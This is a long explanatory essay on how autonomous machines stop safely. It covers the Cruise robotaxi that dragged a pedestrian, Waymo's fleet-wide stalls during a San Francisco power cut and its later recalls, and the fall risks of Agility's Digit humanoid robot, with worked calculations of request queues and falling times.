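After the impact, the software registered a side collision, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one. This triggered what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get out of active traffic. If the software had registered a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

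The software took the location of the impact from the woman's last tracked position. By then, she was so close to the car that the lidars it used for this could detect only one leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track wrongly placed her beside the car. Her missing label did not contribute to this error, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a person.

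An outermost lane stop requires a car to move only if it is not already in the outermost lane. The Cruise car was already there, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had classified the collision wrongly. Cruise described the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable, so a car's response to a collision has to be safe despite them.

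Cruise later updated the software. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 driving systems, the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, and the updated car would have remained stationary. Another possible rule would be to treat any impact with a person as frontal unless the sensors clearly show otherwise. When Cruise's software was unsure what an object was, it already assumed the object was a person, but it made no similarly cautious assumption when it was unsure of the person's position. However, the rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor contacts.

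### What ended the dragging

The car's sensors registered several signs that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes responded when the front wheel ran over the woman. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. Koopman suggests that the software's training data included no pictures of legs sticking out from under the car. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement.

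None of this changed the software's classification of the crash as a side collision. The manoeuvre ended because, at 5.8 seconds, one rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the software registered a vehicle fault, and the degraded state for that fault required a stop. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. Like the module that got Brooks's robot moving again after it had been idle for a few seconds, this rule worked without any information about the cause. The car took another 3 seconds to stop, however, and by then it had already dragged the pedestrian.

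A rule that combined the earlier evidence might have prevented the movement altogether. The software had lost track of a nearby pedestrian, the car had then hit an object that the software classified as probably a person, and the software had recorded a disturbance at a front wheel. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

The next day, Cruise showed or tried to show regulators a video of the crash, but connection problems may have kept some of them from seeing it. Cruise did not mention the dragging. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later left the robotaxi business, as NBC Miami reported.

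### Koopman's case for staying put

Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who could see and hear what was happening around a car. The robotaxi requested their help, but it started to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping. They were connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the woman. If the car had waited a few seconds, they might have had a chance to keep it still.

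Koopman argues that, given how immature the technology was, a car should not move by itself after a crash that may have injured someone. A human driver or a very fast remote operator should decide whether to move it. At the very least, the software should first locate every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car. Scenes after a crash vary a great deal, and the crash may have damaged or blocked the sensors, so the software is least reliable when it has to choose a manoeuvre. On a city street, a short wait does little harm compared with a wrong manoeuvre.

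Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed the quick pull-over because the public and the city had criticised its cars for blocking streets. The published parts of Exponent's report give no reason for the manoeuvre other than reaching a minimal risk condition.

Human confirmation would not have guaranteed a good decision. The remote staff initially described the crash as a "minor collision", although one of them recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet. The first clips the car sent them showed the impact but not what followed. If staff can approve a move after glancing at such a clip, they may make the same mistake as the software. They need a view of the area around and under the car, and an instruction to keep it still when in doubt. They might also take longer to answer if many cars called at once.

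### On a railway crossing or a fast road

Waiting has its own risk, which depends on where the car is. Let $q$ be the probability that moving the car will injure someone under or beside it, and $H_{\text{move}}$ the harm if it does. Let $r$ be the probability that another vehicle hits the stationary car before a person answers, and $H_{\text{wait}}$ the harm from that. Waiting is better when

$$q\,H_{\text{move}} > r\,H_{\text{wait}}$$

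On the street in San Francisco, $q$ was high because the car had just hit a presumed pedestrian. Traffic there was slow, with a limit of 40 kilometres an hour, so $r$ was low for a wait of a few seconds.

$r$ can be close to 1 when the car is on a railway crossing and a train is approaching. A person trapped under the car would also be in the train's path, so moving may be the lesser harm even if the software is certain that someone is there. AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Entered Phoenix Light-Rail Tracks, Prompting Passenger to Exit* describes a January 2026 case in which the car stopped on the tracks as a train approached, and the passenger got out. In November 2026 another Waymo car got stuck on trolley tracks in San Diego and reversed off them through the lowered barrier, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*.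 The barrier was damaged, but there was no report of a train hitting the car. Neither car had hit a person, so Koopman's rule would not have applied. But a rule that made every stopped car wait for permission to move could have kept the San Diego car on the tracks.

A stationary car is harder to avoid in fast traffic. According to Exponent, a driver needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Assuming a response time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a driver travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs about 37 metres to stop. At 110 kilometres an hour the distance is about 143 metres, and each approaching driver has to notice the car in time. This is why, in the SAE standard's example of a failure on a freeway, the car leaves the active lanes before it stops.

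Most collisions on such a road are with other vehicles. A person is then unlikely to be under the car, so pulling over is usually right. If the car has hit a person, pulling over may drag them, but stopping in place leaves them and any passengers at risk of being hit by another vehicle.

Koopman's rule is therefore a good default for city streets, with exceptions for places where a stationary car is in immediate danger. Engineers can mark railway crossings and fast roads on the map in advance, and the car can still use the map when a person under the bumper blocks its lidar. But the exceptions then depend on an accurate map, and the one used in San Francisco mislabelled the edge of a lane.

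### Choosing a stop with damaged perception

A car needs information about its surroundings to choose a safe place to stop, and it may be stopping because that information has become unreliable. In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith gives the example of a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The shoulder may be empty, but the car can no longer detect whether the way there is clear. Its best option may be to stop in its lane, switch on its flashers and call for help.

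Smith would not count that stop as a full success. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can still reach, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches one, however poor its design. Smith therefore separates the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which a working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane, because no driver could do better. After the deer strike, the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed even if it chose the best option still available.

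The car in the deer example can detect that its sensors are gone and choose a manoeuvre that doesn't need them. Cruise's degraded states worked on the same principle. But Exponent found no failed sensor and no software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash, and the car was not in a degraded state when it hit the woman. Every part was working as designed, but the car's estimate of her position was wrong. The software therefore had no signal that it should avoid a manoeuvre that relied on accurate perception.

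The robotaxi company Zoox has also had trouble detecting people right beside a stationary car. On 8 May 2025 a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the person. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that below 0.5 metres a second the software could lose track of somebody lying at certain spots beside the vehicle and drive off. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles. The vehicles also had a separate system that detected impacts and notified remote staff, but this protects a person on the ground only if the car stays still until the staff respond.

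## Waymo's robotaxis in 2025 and 2026: stopping as a traffic hazard

Cruise's car dragged a woman because it moved after it had stopped. Koopman proposed keeping such a car still until a person has checked the scene. One car waiting on a slow street does little harm. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars by February 2026, and when many of them waited for a person at the same time, they blocked junctions, buses and an ambulance.

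### The power cut of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then go in the order they arrived. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The software sometimes also asks remote staff to confirm that the car may go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution early in its service, and it had worked well in smaller power cuts.

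A car that has asked for confirmation at a traffic light that has lost power waits for the answer. Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides, describes how these waits built up (Waymo, 2026). The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began returning cars to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions. At 5.55 pm Waymo suspended its rides and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back. Some cars had stopped in the middle of a junction, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

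Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted under the state's rules as needing outside help. That is an average of about two stops per car, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Staff had to fetch the remaining cars, about 60 in all.

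*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. An ambulance that set out at 5.14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. The crew's colleagues called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5.28 pm, and again at 5.55 pm to ask when somebody would come. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

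Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that afternoon and evening. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold, on a day when the city's emergency number received about 40 per cent more calls than usual. SFMTA warns that its records omit many incidents because staff were too busy to write reports, and that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. Even so, the times of the ambulance's delay and the hotline calls are precise enough to show that stationary cars held up emergency crews.

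Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The cars were still on the street, and one on its way to a depot may have several more dark junctions to cross.

### How a queue of requests grows

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but do not watch or steer them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an agent replies with information or advice, such as a path around an obstacle, according to a Waymo letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The car can reject the advice. Agents reply within seconds on average, but in most cases the car has already resolved the question by itself. About 70 agents, or one for every 43 cars, were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

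This is enough as long as few cars need help at once. Suppose requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ a minute and the staff can clear $\mu$ a minute. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\mu$, the backlog $Q$ after $t$ minutes and the wait $W$ for a new request are

$$Q = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W = \frac{Q}{\mu}$$

Waymo has not disclosed how many requests its cars sent that evening, so the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty available agents each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. In the dark part of the city, 500 cars are driving, and each reaches a light that needs confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. They send 50 requests a minute, so the backlog grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait two and a half minutes. If requests kept arriving at the same rate, the queue would reach 600 after an hour, the wait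 would be 15 minutes, and it would continue to grow without limit.

With 500 cars there cannot be 600 requests, of course. A car that is waiting sends no new ones, so the queue levels off once enough cars are standing still. Each of the $N$ cars then alternates between $T$ minutes of driving and $W$ minutes of waiting, and in that time the staff answer one request from every car. It follows that $N = \mu\,(T + W)$, or

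$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T$$

| Cars in the dark area | Wait for an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Half a minute | 10 |
| 500 | 2.5 minutes | 100 |
| 1,000 | 15 minutes | 600 |

The 20 agents can keep up with at most 400 cars. Each additional car adds one to the number standing still. A company that tests the check with 200 cars finds that each car waits half a minute, which few drivers behind it will mind. With 1,000 cars and the same staff, more than half the fleet is blocking the road.

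The real queue was probably worse than in this example, which assumes that a car can leave as soon as it gets its answer. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent answers the second car in a lane first, that car still cannot move, and the agent's work is wasted unless somebody also answers the car in front. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and he suspects that such a system could make delays grow well beyond what the staff shortage would explain. He offered this as speculation before Waymo confirmed the backlog.

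Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that other experts first suspected the mobile phone network had failed and cut the cars off from the staff. In its filing, Waymo instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests. It also told the senator that a car that loses its connection can drive on to a suitable place and pull over. If that works as designed, a car with no connection might have cleared the junction sooner than a connected car waiting in the queue.

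Smith also asks whether a car that pauses in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that should end a failed trip. Under the SAE standard, a level 4 car must reach that condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better description of a robotaxi that stops in traffic where a human driver would not and stays there until an agent answers.

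### One rule in every car

Waymo's cars failed together because they run the same software, with the same rules, and a power cut puts every car in the area in the same situation. Similarly, one design error can disable both relays in a factory robot's motor supply.

Suppose each of 800 cars gets stuck for an hour once in every thousand hours. If the causes are independent, fewer than one car on average is stuck at any given moment, and a tow truck can deal with it. If the cause is always a shared one, nothing happens for 999 hours and then all 800 cars are stuck at once. The average time stuck per car is the same in both cases, so a company that tracks only the average can't tell them apart.

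When the traffic lights at a junction are out, some human drivers are too timid and others too bold. A timid driver holds up one lane, though, and the driver at the next junction will probably behave differently. Robotaxis in a fleet lack this variety because they run the same software, but a single update can correct every car.

Waymo used that advantage after the power cut. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's director of product management as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the example above, if each car asked only a fifth as often, the same 20 agents could keep up with 2,000 cars instead of 400. An alarm now also alerts Waymo to a sudden increase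 in these requests. This would help in a similar outage, because during the power cut the requests began to pile up almost an hour before Waymo suspended its service.

The cars share the new rule too. If somebody marked the wrong region, every car there would stop making the extra check at the same time, at junctions where the lights might be dark for a different reason.

A power cut was also easy to foresee. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that California loses power all the time, and Koopman called the evening a preview of what would happen in an earthquake. The city had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without effective help, until the mayor texted Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July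 2026, a state law requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews to a human within 30 seconds. At a hearing in March, Waymo could not say how many extra staff it had hired for such surges.

### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

After the Independence Day fireworks in San Francisco, crowds leaving the waterfront and other viewing points filled the streets, and Waymo's cars got stuck in the jam. Some ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, writes that Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and remove the cars.

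These cars did not stop because of a rule, and a remote agent could not have restarted them. A safe state is one in which a machine can remain. A factory arm can stay where it is all weekend without power, but an electric robotaxi waiting in traffic has to keep its computers and sensors running, which uses the energy it needs to leave. The cautious choice is therefore to leave a jam, or avoid entering one, while the car still has enough charge to reach a parking space.

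### Cars that should have stopped

Most of Waymo's trouble with regulators in 2026 came from the opposite failure, in which cars kept driving when they should have stopped or stayed out. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled the cars in June. Several had driven past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones. This kind of recall is a software update, and the cars stay in service.

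The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal recall notice that reports at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to keep cars away from closed lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that construction crews had coned off.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, without a collision or an injury. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then paused its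 freeway trips in the rest of the country. To return to California's freeways, it must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

The officers on Highway 280 were carrying out what Californians call a traffic break. A patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which clears the road ahead for people to remove debris or deal with a crash. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the first one he met confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. There is no sign or lane marking for this. If a robotaxi's software treats the patrol car as a slow vehicle that often changes lanes, overtaking it is a reasonable decision.

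On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct the traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its cars. Like the Cruise and Zoox cars, Waymo's cars had stopped at these junctions but moved off too soon, when police officers were signalling them to stay stopped.

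Remote staff can also cause a failure of this kind. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one followed it. A request for help therefore makes a car safer only if the agent has time to look properly, and a long queue of requests can reduce that time.

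After the power cut, Waymo made its cars more decisive at dark junctions, while the November recall required them to hold back at junctions under police control. The two conditions often coincide, as they did in December, when officers directed traffic by hand at some of the junctions where the lights had failed. The December update may not have contributed to the later failures, but changing a single threshold for stopping cannot fix both problems. Raising it would make cars block fewer dark junctions but ignore more officers, and lowering it would do the reverse. To improve on both, the software has to distinguish an unattended junction from one where an officer is directing traffic.

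### Stops that anyone can trigger

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found they could disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. They did this to Waymo and Cruise cars while the state was deciding whether to let both companies expand. The cars stood still until somebody removed the cone. The protesters needed no technical knowledge. The software's rule to stop was sensible, since a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet may have hit something.

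Anyone who can create the conditions that trigger a stop can stop a robotaxi, for example by putting a cone on its bonnet. A factory can limit this risk by controlling who enters the building, but a robotaxi drives on public roads, where anyone can approach it. If its designers made it ignore cones on the bonnet, it might also ignore an object that had landed there in a crash.

Hand signals raise the same difficulty. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. If the car obeys anyone who raises a hand, any passer-by can hold it at a junction, but if it obeys only people in police uniform, it may drive past a road worker who is keeping traffic away from a hole. A needless halt usually wastes some time, while wrongly driving on can kill someone. This is a reason for the car to obey a signal to stop from almost anybody and be much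 stricter about signals to go. However, a car that follows this rule is easy to obstruct, and a group of people could block a street by stopping several robotaxis.

### Waymo's injury rates

Waymo's main argument for its cars is that they injure fewer people than human drivers do. In the letter to the senator, it says that over their first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. For San Francisco alone, it reports 88 per cent fewer.

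The method is a comparison of rates. If Waymo's cars have $c_W$ crashes of some kind in $m_W$ miles, and human drivers have $c_H$ in $m_H$ miles, the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{c_W / m_W}{c_H / m_H}$$

Waymo (2024) told the San Francisco authorities that, over the first 25 million miles, its cars had 81 per cent fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers, 72 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 57 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police. The figures for serious crashes are more dependable because human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported. Waymo calculates the rates itself, but it publishes its mileage and crash reports, so others can check them.

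The human average that Waymo is compared with includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars without automatic braking. That average is the right baseline for judging whether a city's streets are getting safer. Waymo's advantage would be smaller against a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

There is also too little evidence about deaths. About 40,000 people die on United States roads each year, according to Waymo's letter, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 80 million miles for every death. At that rate, average drivers would have had one or two deaths in 127 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, that could easily be luck. The figures also describe mainly city streets, because Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025.

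It is also unclear how much of the safety record is due to the software alone. All seven robotaxi and self-driving truck companies that the senator's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. If the record depends on staff answering within seconds, it may not hold when they take much longer.

These reservations are unlikely to reverse a reduction as large as 90 per cent, and it would be hard to justify taking the cars off city streets because of one bad evening. But crash statistics don't count the harm that stationary cars do to people such as a patient whose ambulance comes 40 minutes late or the passengers of a blocked bus.

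San Francisco has asked the state to make companies disclose the number, location and duration of their cars' long stops. Waymo treats these records as confidential, though it voluntarily released its totals for the power cut. At the hearing in March, its representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without the durations, nobody outside the company can calculate how many hours its cars block roads per million miles, or compare that with the injuries they prevent.

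## The humanoid robot Digit: stopping without falling over

Digit, a two-legged robot that Agility Robotics of Oregon builds to move bins in warehouses and factories, needs its motors just to stand. A robotaxi with a flat battery blocks the road but stays upright. In 2023, a Digit robot collapsed while stacking boxes at a trade show. The video spread so widely that Agility issued a statement denying that the robot had switched itself off because of the nature of the work, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots*.

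### How fast a robot falls

A standing robot behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stiff rod that pivots at the floor. The further the rod leans, the harder gravity tips it over. For a small lean $\theta$, a rod of length $l$ and gravity $g$, the lean accelerates at

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\,\theta$$

If the rod starts at rest with a lean of $\theta_0$, then after $t$ seconds it leans by

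$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}$$

If the robot's weight is centred 1 metre above the floor, the time constant $\tau$ is about 0.32 seconds. Once the fall is under way, the lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. The mass cancels out, so a heavy robot falls as fast as a light one of the same height.

| Seconds after the power goes off | Lean |
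| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1° |
| 0.5 | 2.5° |
| 1.0 | 11° |
| 1.2 | 21° |
| 1.7 | On the floor |

The last row uses the full equation, because the simple one is accurate only for small angles.

If the power comes back early enough, the robot can push itself upright with its ankles. Suppose its feet reach 10 centimetres in front of the ankles. The ankles can stop a forward fall only while

$$l\,(\theta + \tau\dot\theta) < 0.1 \text{ metres}$$

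The second term is there because a robot already moving forward will lean further before it stops. In the example, the robot passes the limit after 0.56 seconds, when it leans by less than 3 degrees and would still look upright. After that it has to take a step.

A walking robot has to take a step to stop. At 1 metre a second, it must put a foot about 0.32 metres ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest above that foot. Roboticists call this spot the capture point. If the robot locks its joints mid-stride with the front foot short of the capture point, it tips over the foot. Brakes like those that hold up a factory arm would therefore keep a humanoid standing only if it was already still, with its weight over its feet.

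In this model the weight hits the floor at 4.4 metres a second, and the head of a robot 1.8 metres tall hits it at about 8 metres a second. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which would slow the head and change where it lands, but anyone within about a body length could be hit. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in Machine Design by the safety supplier FORT Robotics, warns that a fall caused by cutting the power may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

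### From a stop button to a controlled stop

*Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, describes the history of Digit's safety design. The company grew out of a university research group that worked far from the public and paid little attention to safety. By the third generation of Digit, the only industrial safety equipment was a remote emergency stop, which somebody had to press after noticing the danger.

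Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. When the robot lost communication with the controller, it fell, and the company acknowledges that this created new risks. A factory arm is designed to stop when a wire breaks, but if a robot that needs power to stay upright is designed the same way, a dropped connection can make it fall.

The next version had a safety controller, an industrial computer separate from the main one, that could intervene if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. Agility gave Digit a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a halt under power and then cuts the power. Digit also used this stop when it lost a connection. On-site staff got a control pendant. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller met performance level d, the default for a factory arm's protective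 stop.

That rating covers the safety controller's functions, but commanding a stop doesn't keep the robot balanced. Before the power goes off, Digit has to bring its feet under its weight and lower itself into a posture it can hold without motors. Other software must control that movement. If the fault is in the balancing software, the safety controller can command a stop that the robot is unable to carry out.

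The balancing software may also be learned. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller for the robot's whole body. If the category 1 stop relies on this controller, engineers need separate evidence that it can stop the robot from any stride and with any load, even after a shove. A simpler fallback controller might be easier to check, but it would still have to keep the robot balanced.

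Agility did not consider these additions enough to protect people, and has kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers. At a car-parts factory owned by Schaeffler, Digit works behind plexiglass because it cannot detect people, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*. A large enough enclosure protects people from a falling robot as well as from a moving arm. Much of the industry had fewer safeguards. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, telling a trade show that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button.

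### Digit 5: avoid, stop or sit

Fences take up space and prevent the robot from sharing jobs with people. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argues in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass enclosure.

In September 2026 Agility announced Digit 5, which it designed to work without one. According to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026), the robot is nearly 1.8 metres tall, weighs 129 kilograms and can lift about 23 kilograms. The earlier Digit weighed about 65 kilograms, so a fall from the same height releases about twice the energy.

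Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. It gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and has an independent safety controller. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects.

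| Response | Needed to carry it out | Needed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step out of the way | Detection of the person and their direction, free floor, power, balance control | Power and balance control |
| Stop and stand | Detection of the person, power, balance control | Power and balance control for as long as it stands |
| Sit down | Detection of the person, room to sit, power, balance control | Nothing, if the posture is stable |
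| Cut the power while standing | Nothing | Nothing, but the robot has fallen |

Standing still is not a safe state for Digit in the strict sense, because the robot can remain standing only while its motors, sensors and software work and its battery, which lasts 90 minutes, has charge. Sitting can be a safe state, but Digit needs a skilled movement to sit down, whereas a factory arm needs no such skill for its emergency stop. The fault that makes a stop necessary may also prevent Digit from sitting down.

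Sitting down also takes time. If Digit needs two seconds to detect someone and sit, which is a guess, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres in that time. Someone who steps round a corner 2 metres away would therefore reach the robot before it finished sitting. Stopping while standing may be quicker, but the robot could then fall on the person. A safe distance for a balancing robot has to account for its height as well as the time it takes to stop.

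A load makes balancing harder. If Digit holds a 23-kilogram bin 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by

$$\frac{23 \times 0.4}{129 + 23} \approx 0.06 \text{ metres}$$

That uses up more than half of the 10-centimetre margin in the earlier example, unless the robot leans back to compensate. It could drop the bin before sitting, but then the bin might land on someone's foot.

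False stops are also a bigger concern than with a fixed arm. Each time the robot mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, it may sit down and get up again, and it can lose its balance in either movement.

### A learned network as the safety switch

All three of Digit 5's responses begin with detecting a person. In a fenced cell, a switch on the gate does this job. The switch has two positions, and an engineer can list the ways it can fail. Digit 5 instead uses a trained network, which can miss a crouching worker even when every component works as designed.

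Agility runs the detector on board the robot, using NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. NVIDIA introduced it as part of Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software for building robots with safety functions. Such hardware can help engineers find a faulty chip or a corrupted calculation, but it can't guarantee that the network recognises a person from an angle that was rare in its training data.

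The detector must be very accurate. At the upper limit of performance level d, a safety function averages one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a robot meets people ten times an hour, a detector held to that limit can miss no more than one person in ten million encounters on average. Counting camera images instead of encounters would make the detector look more reliable than it is, because misses in successive images often have the same cause.

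Agility recognises that a conventional reliability rating isn't enough. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for using AI in safety functions. It wants the specification to cover measuring how well a model performs, identifying what makes it fail, and continuing to check it after deployment, because new conditions can make a model less accurate. But if neither the robot nor anything else in the building detects a person, the robot's log may contain no sign that anything went wrong.

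Independent sensors can reveal such misses. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility has teamed up with FORT Robotics to add sensors outside the robot and a pendant that lets a manager stop it. A fixed sensor could detect someone hidden from Digit's cameras by a shelf. This arrangement again depends on a connection, and the earlier Digit fell when its connection failed. With a controlled stop on board, the robot should instead stop safely if it loses the signal. However, a building-wide radio fault could stop every robot at once, as the power cut did with Waymo's cars.

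### What the evidence covers

Nearly everything known about how Digit 5 behaves around people comes from Agility, including the claims that it detects them reliably, chooses a suitable response and completes it in time. The best-known demonstration is the company's own video. Agility's account of its design history, published before the launch, describes working near people without barriers as a goal. It does not report how often the detector misses people, the robot's stopping distance or the number of falls.

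The company's main figure is 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites. Earlier Digits worked those hours behind barriers, so the figure is evidence about how well the robots do their jobs and how their hardware wears, but not about whether Digit 5 stops for a person who walks up to it.

Even 65,000 hours beside people would be too few to show that Digit fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility plans to deploy around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). If all 800 worked 20 hours a day, they would reach 3 million hours in a little over six months. People would be working beside them in the meantime, so the initial case for safety has to rest on tests with dummies, deliberately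 introduced faults and analysis of the design.

Agility's co-founder Damion Shelton told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). In August, Agility planned to send customers the first Digit 5 robots in December 2026 and to expand after gathering safety data, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. By the launch a month later, Agility had moved early access to 2027.

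### A standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers a robot like Digit at work. The proposal for a new standard, which BSI has put online, explains why. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of an industrial robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The standard was a working draft in June 2025, and a year later it had reached the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. A further draft and a vote normally follow before publication. Part 1 covers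 only the robot, and ISO plans a second part on how to install and use it.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would cover Digit in a warehouse, but not a humanoid in a shop or a home, where Agility eventually wants to sell robots. Agility proposed the standard and is helping write it. Manufacturers commonly do both, and they know the machines best, but Agility's role gives the other committee members a reason to examine how the draft defines an acceptable stop.

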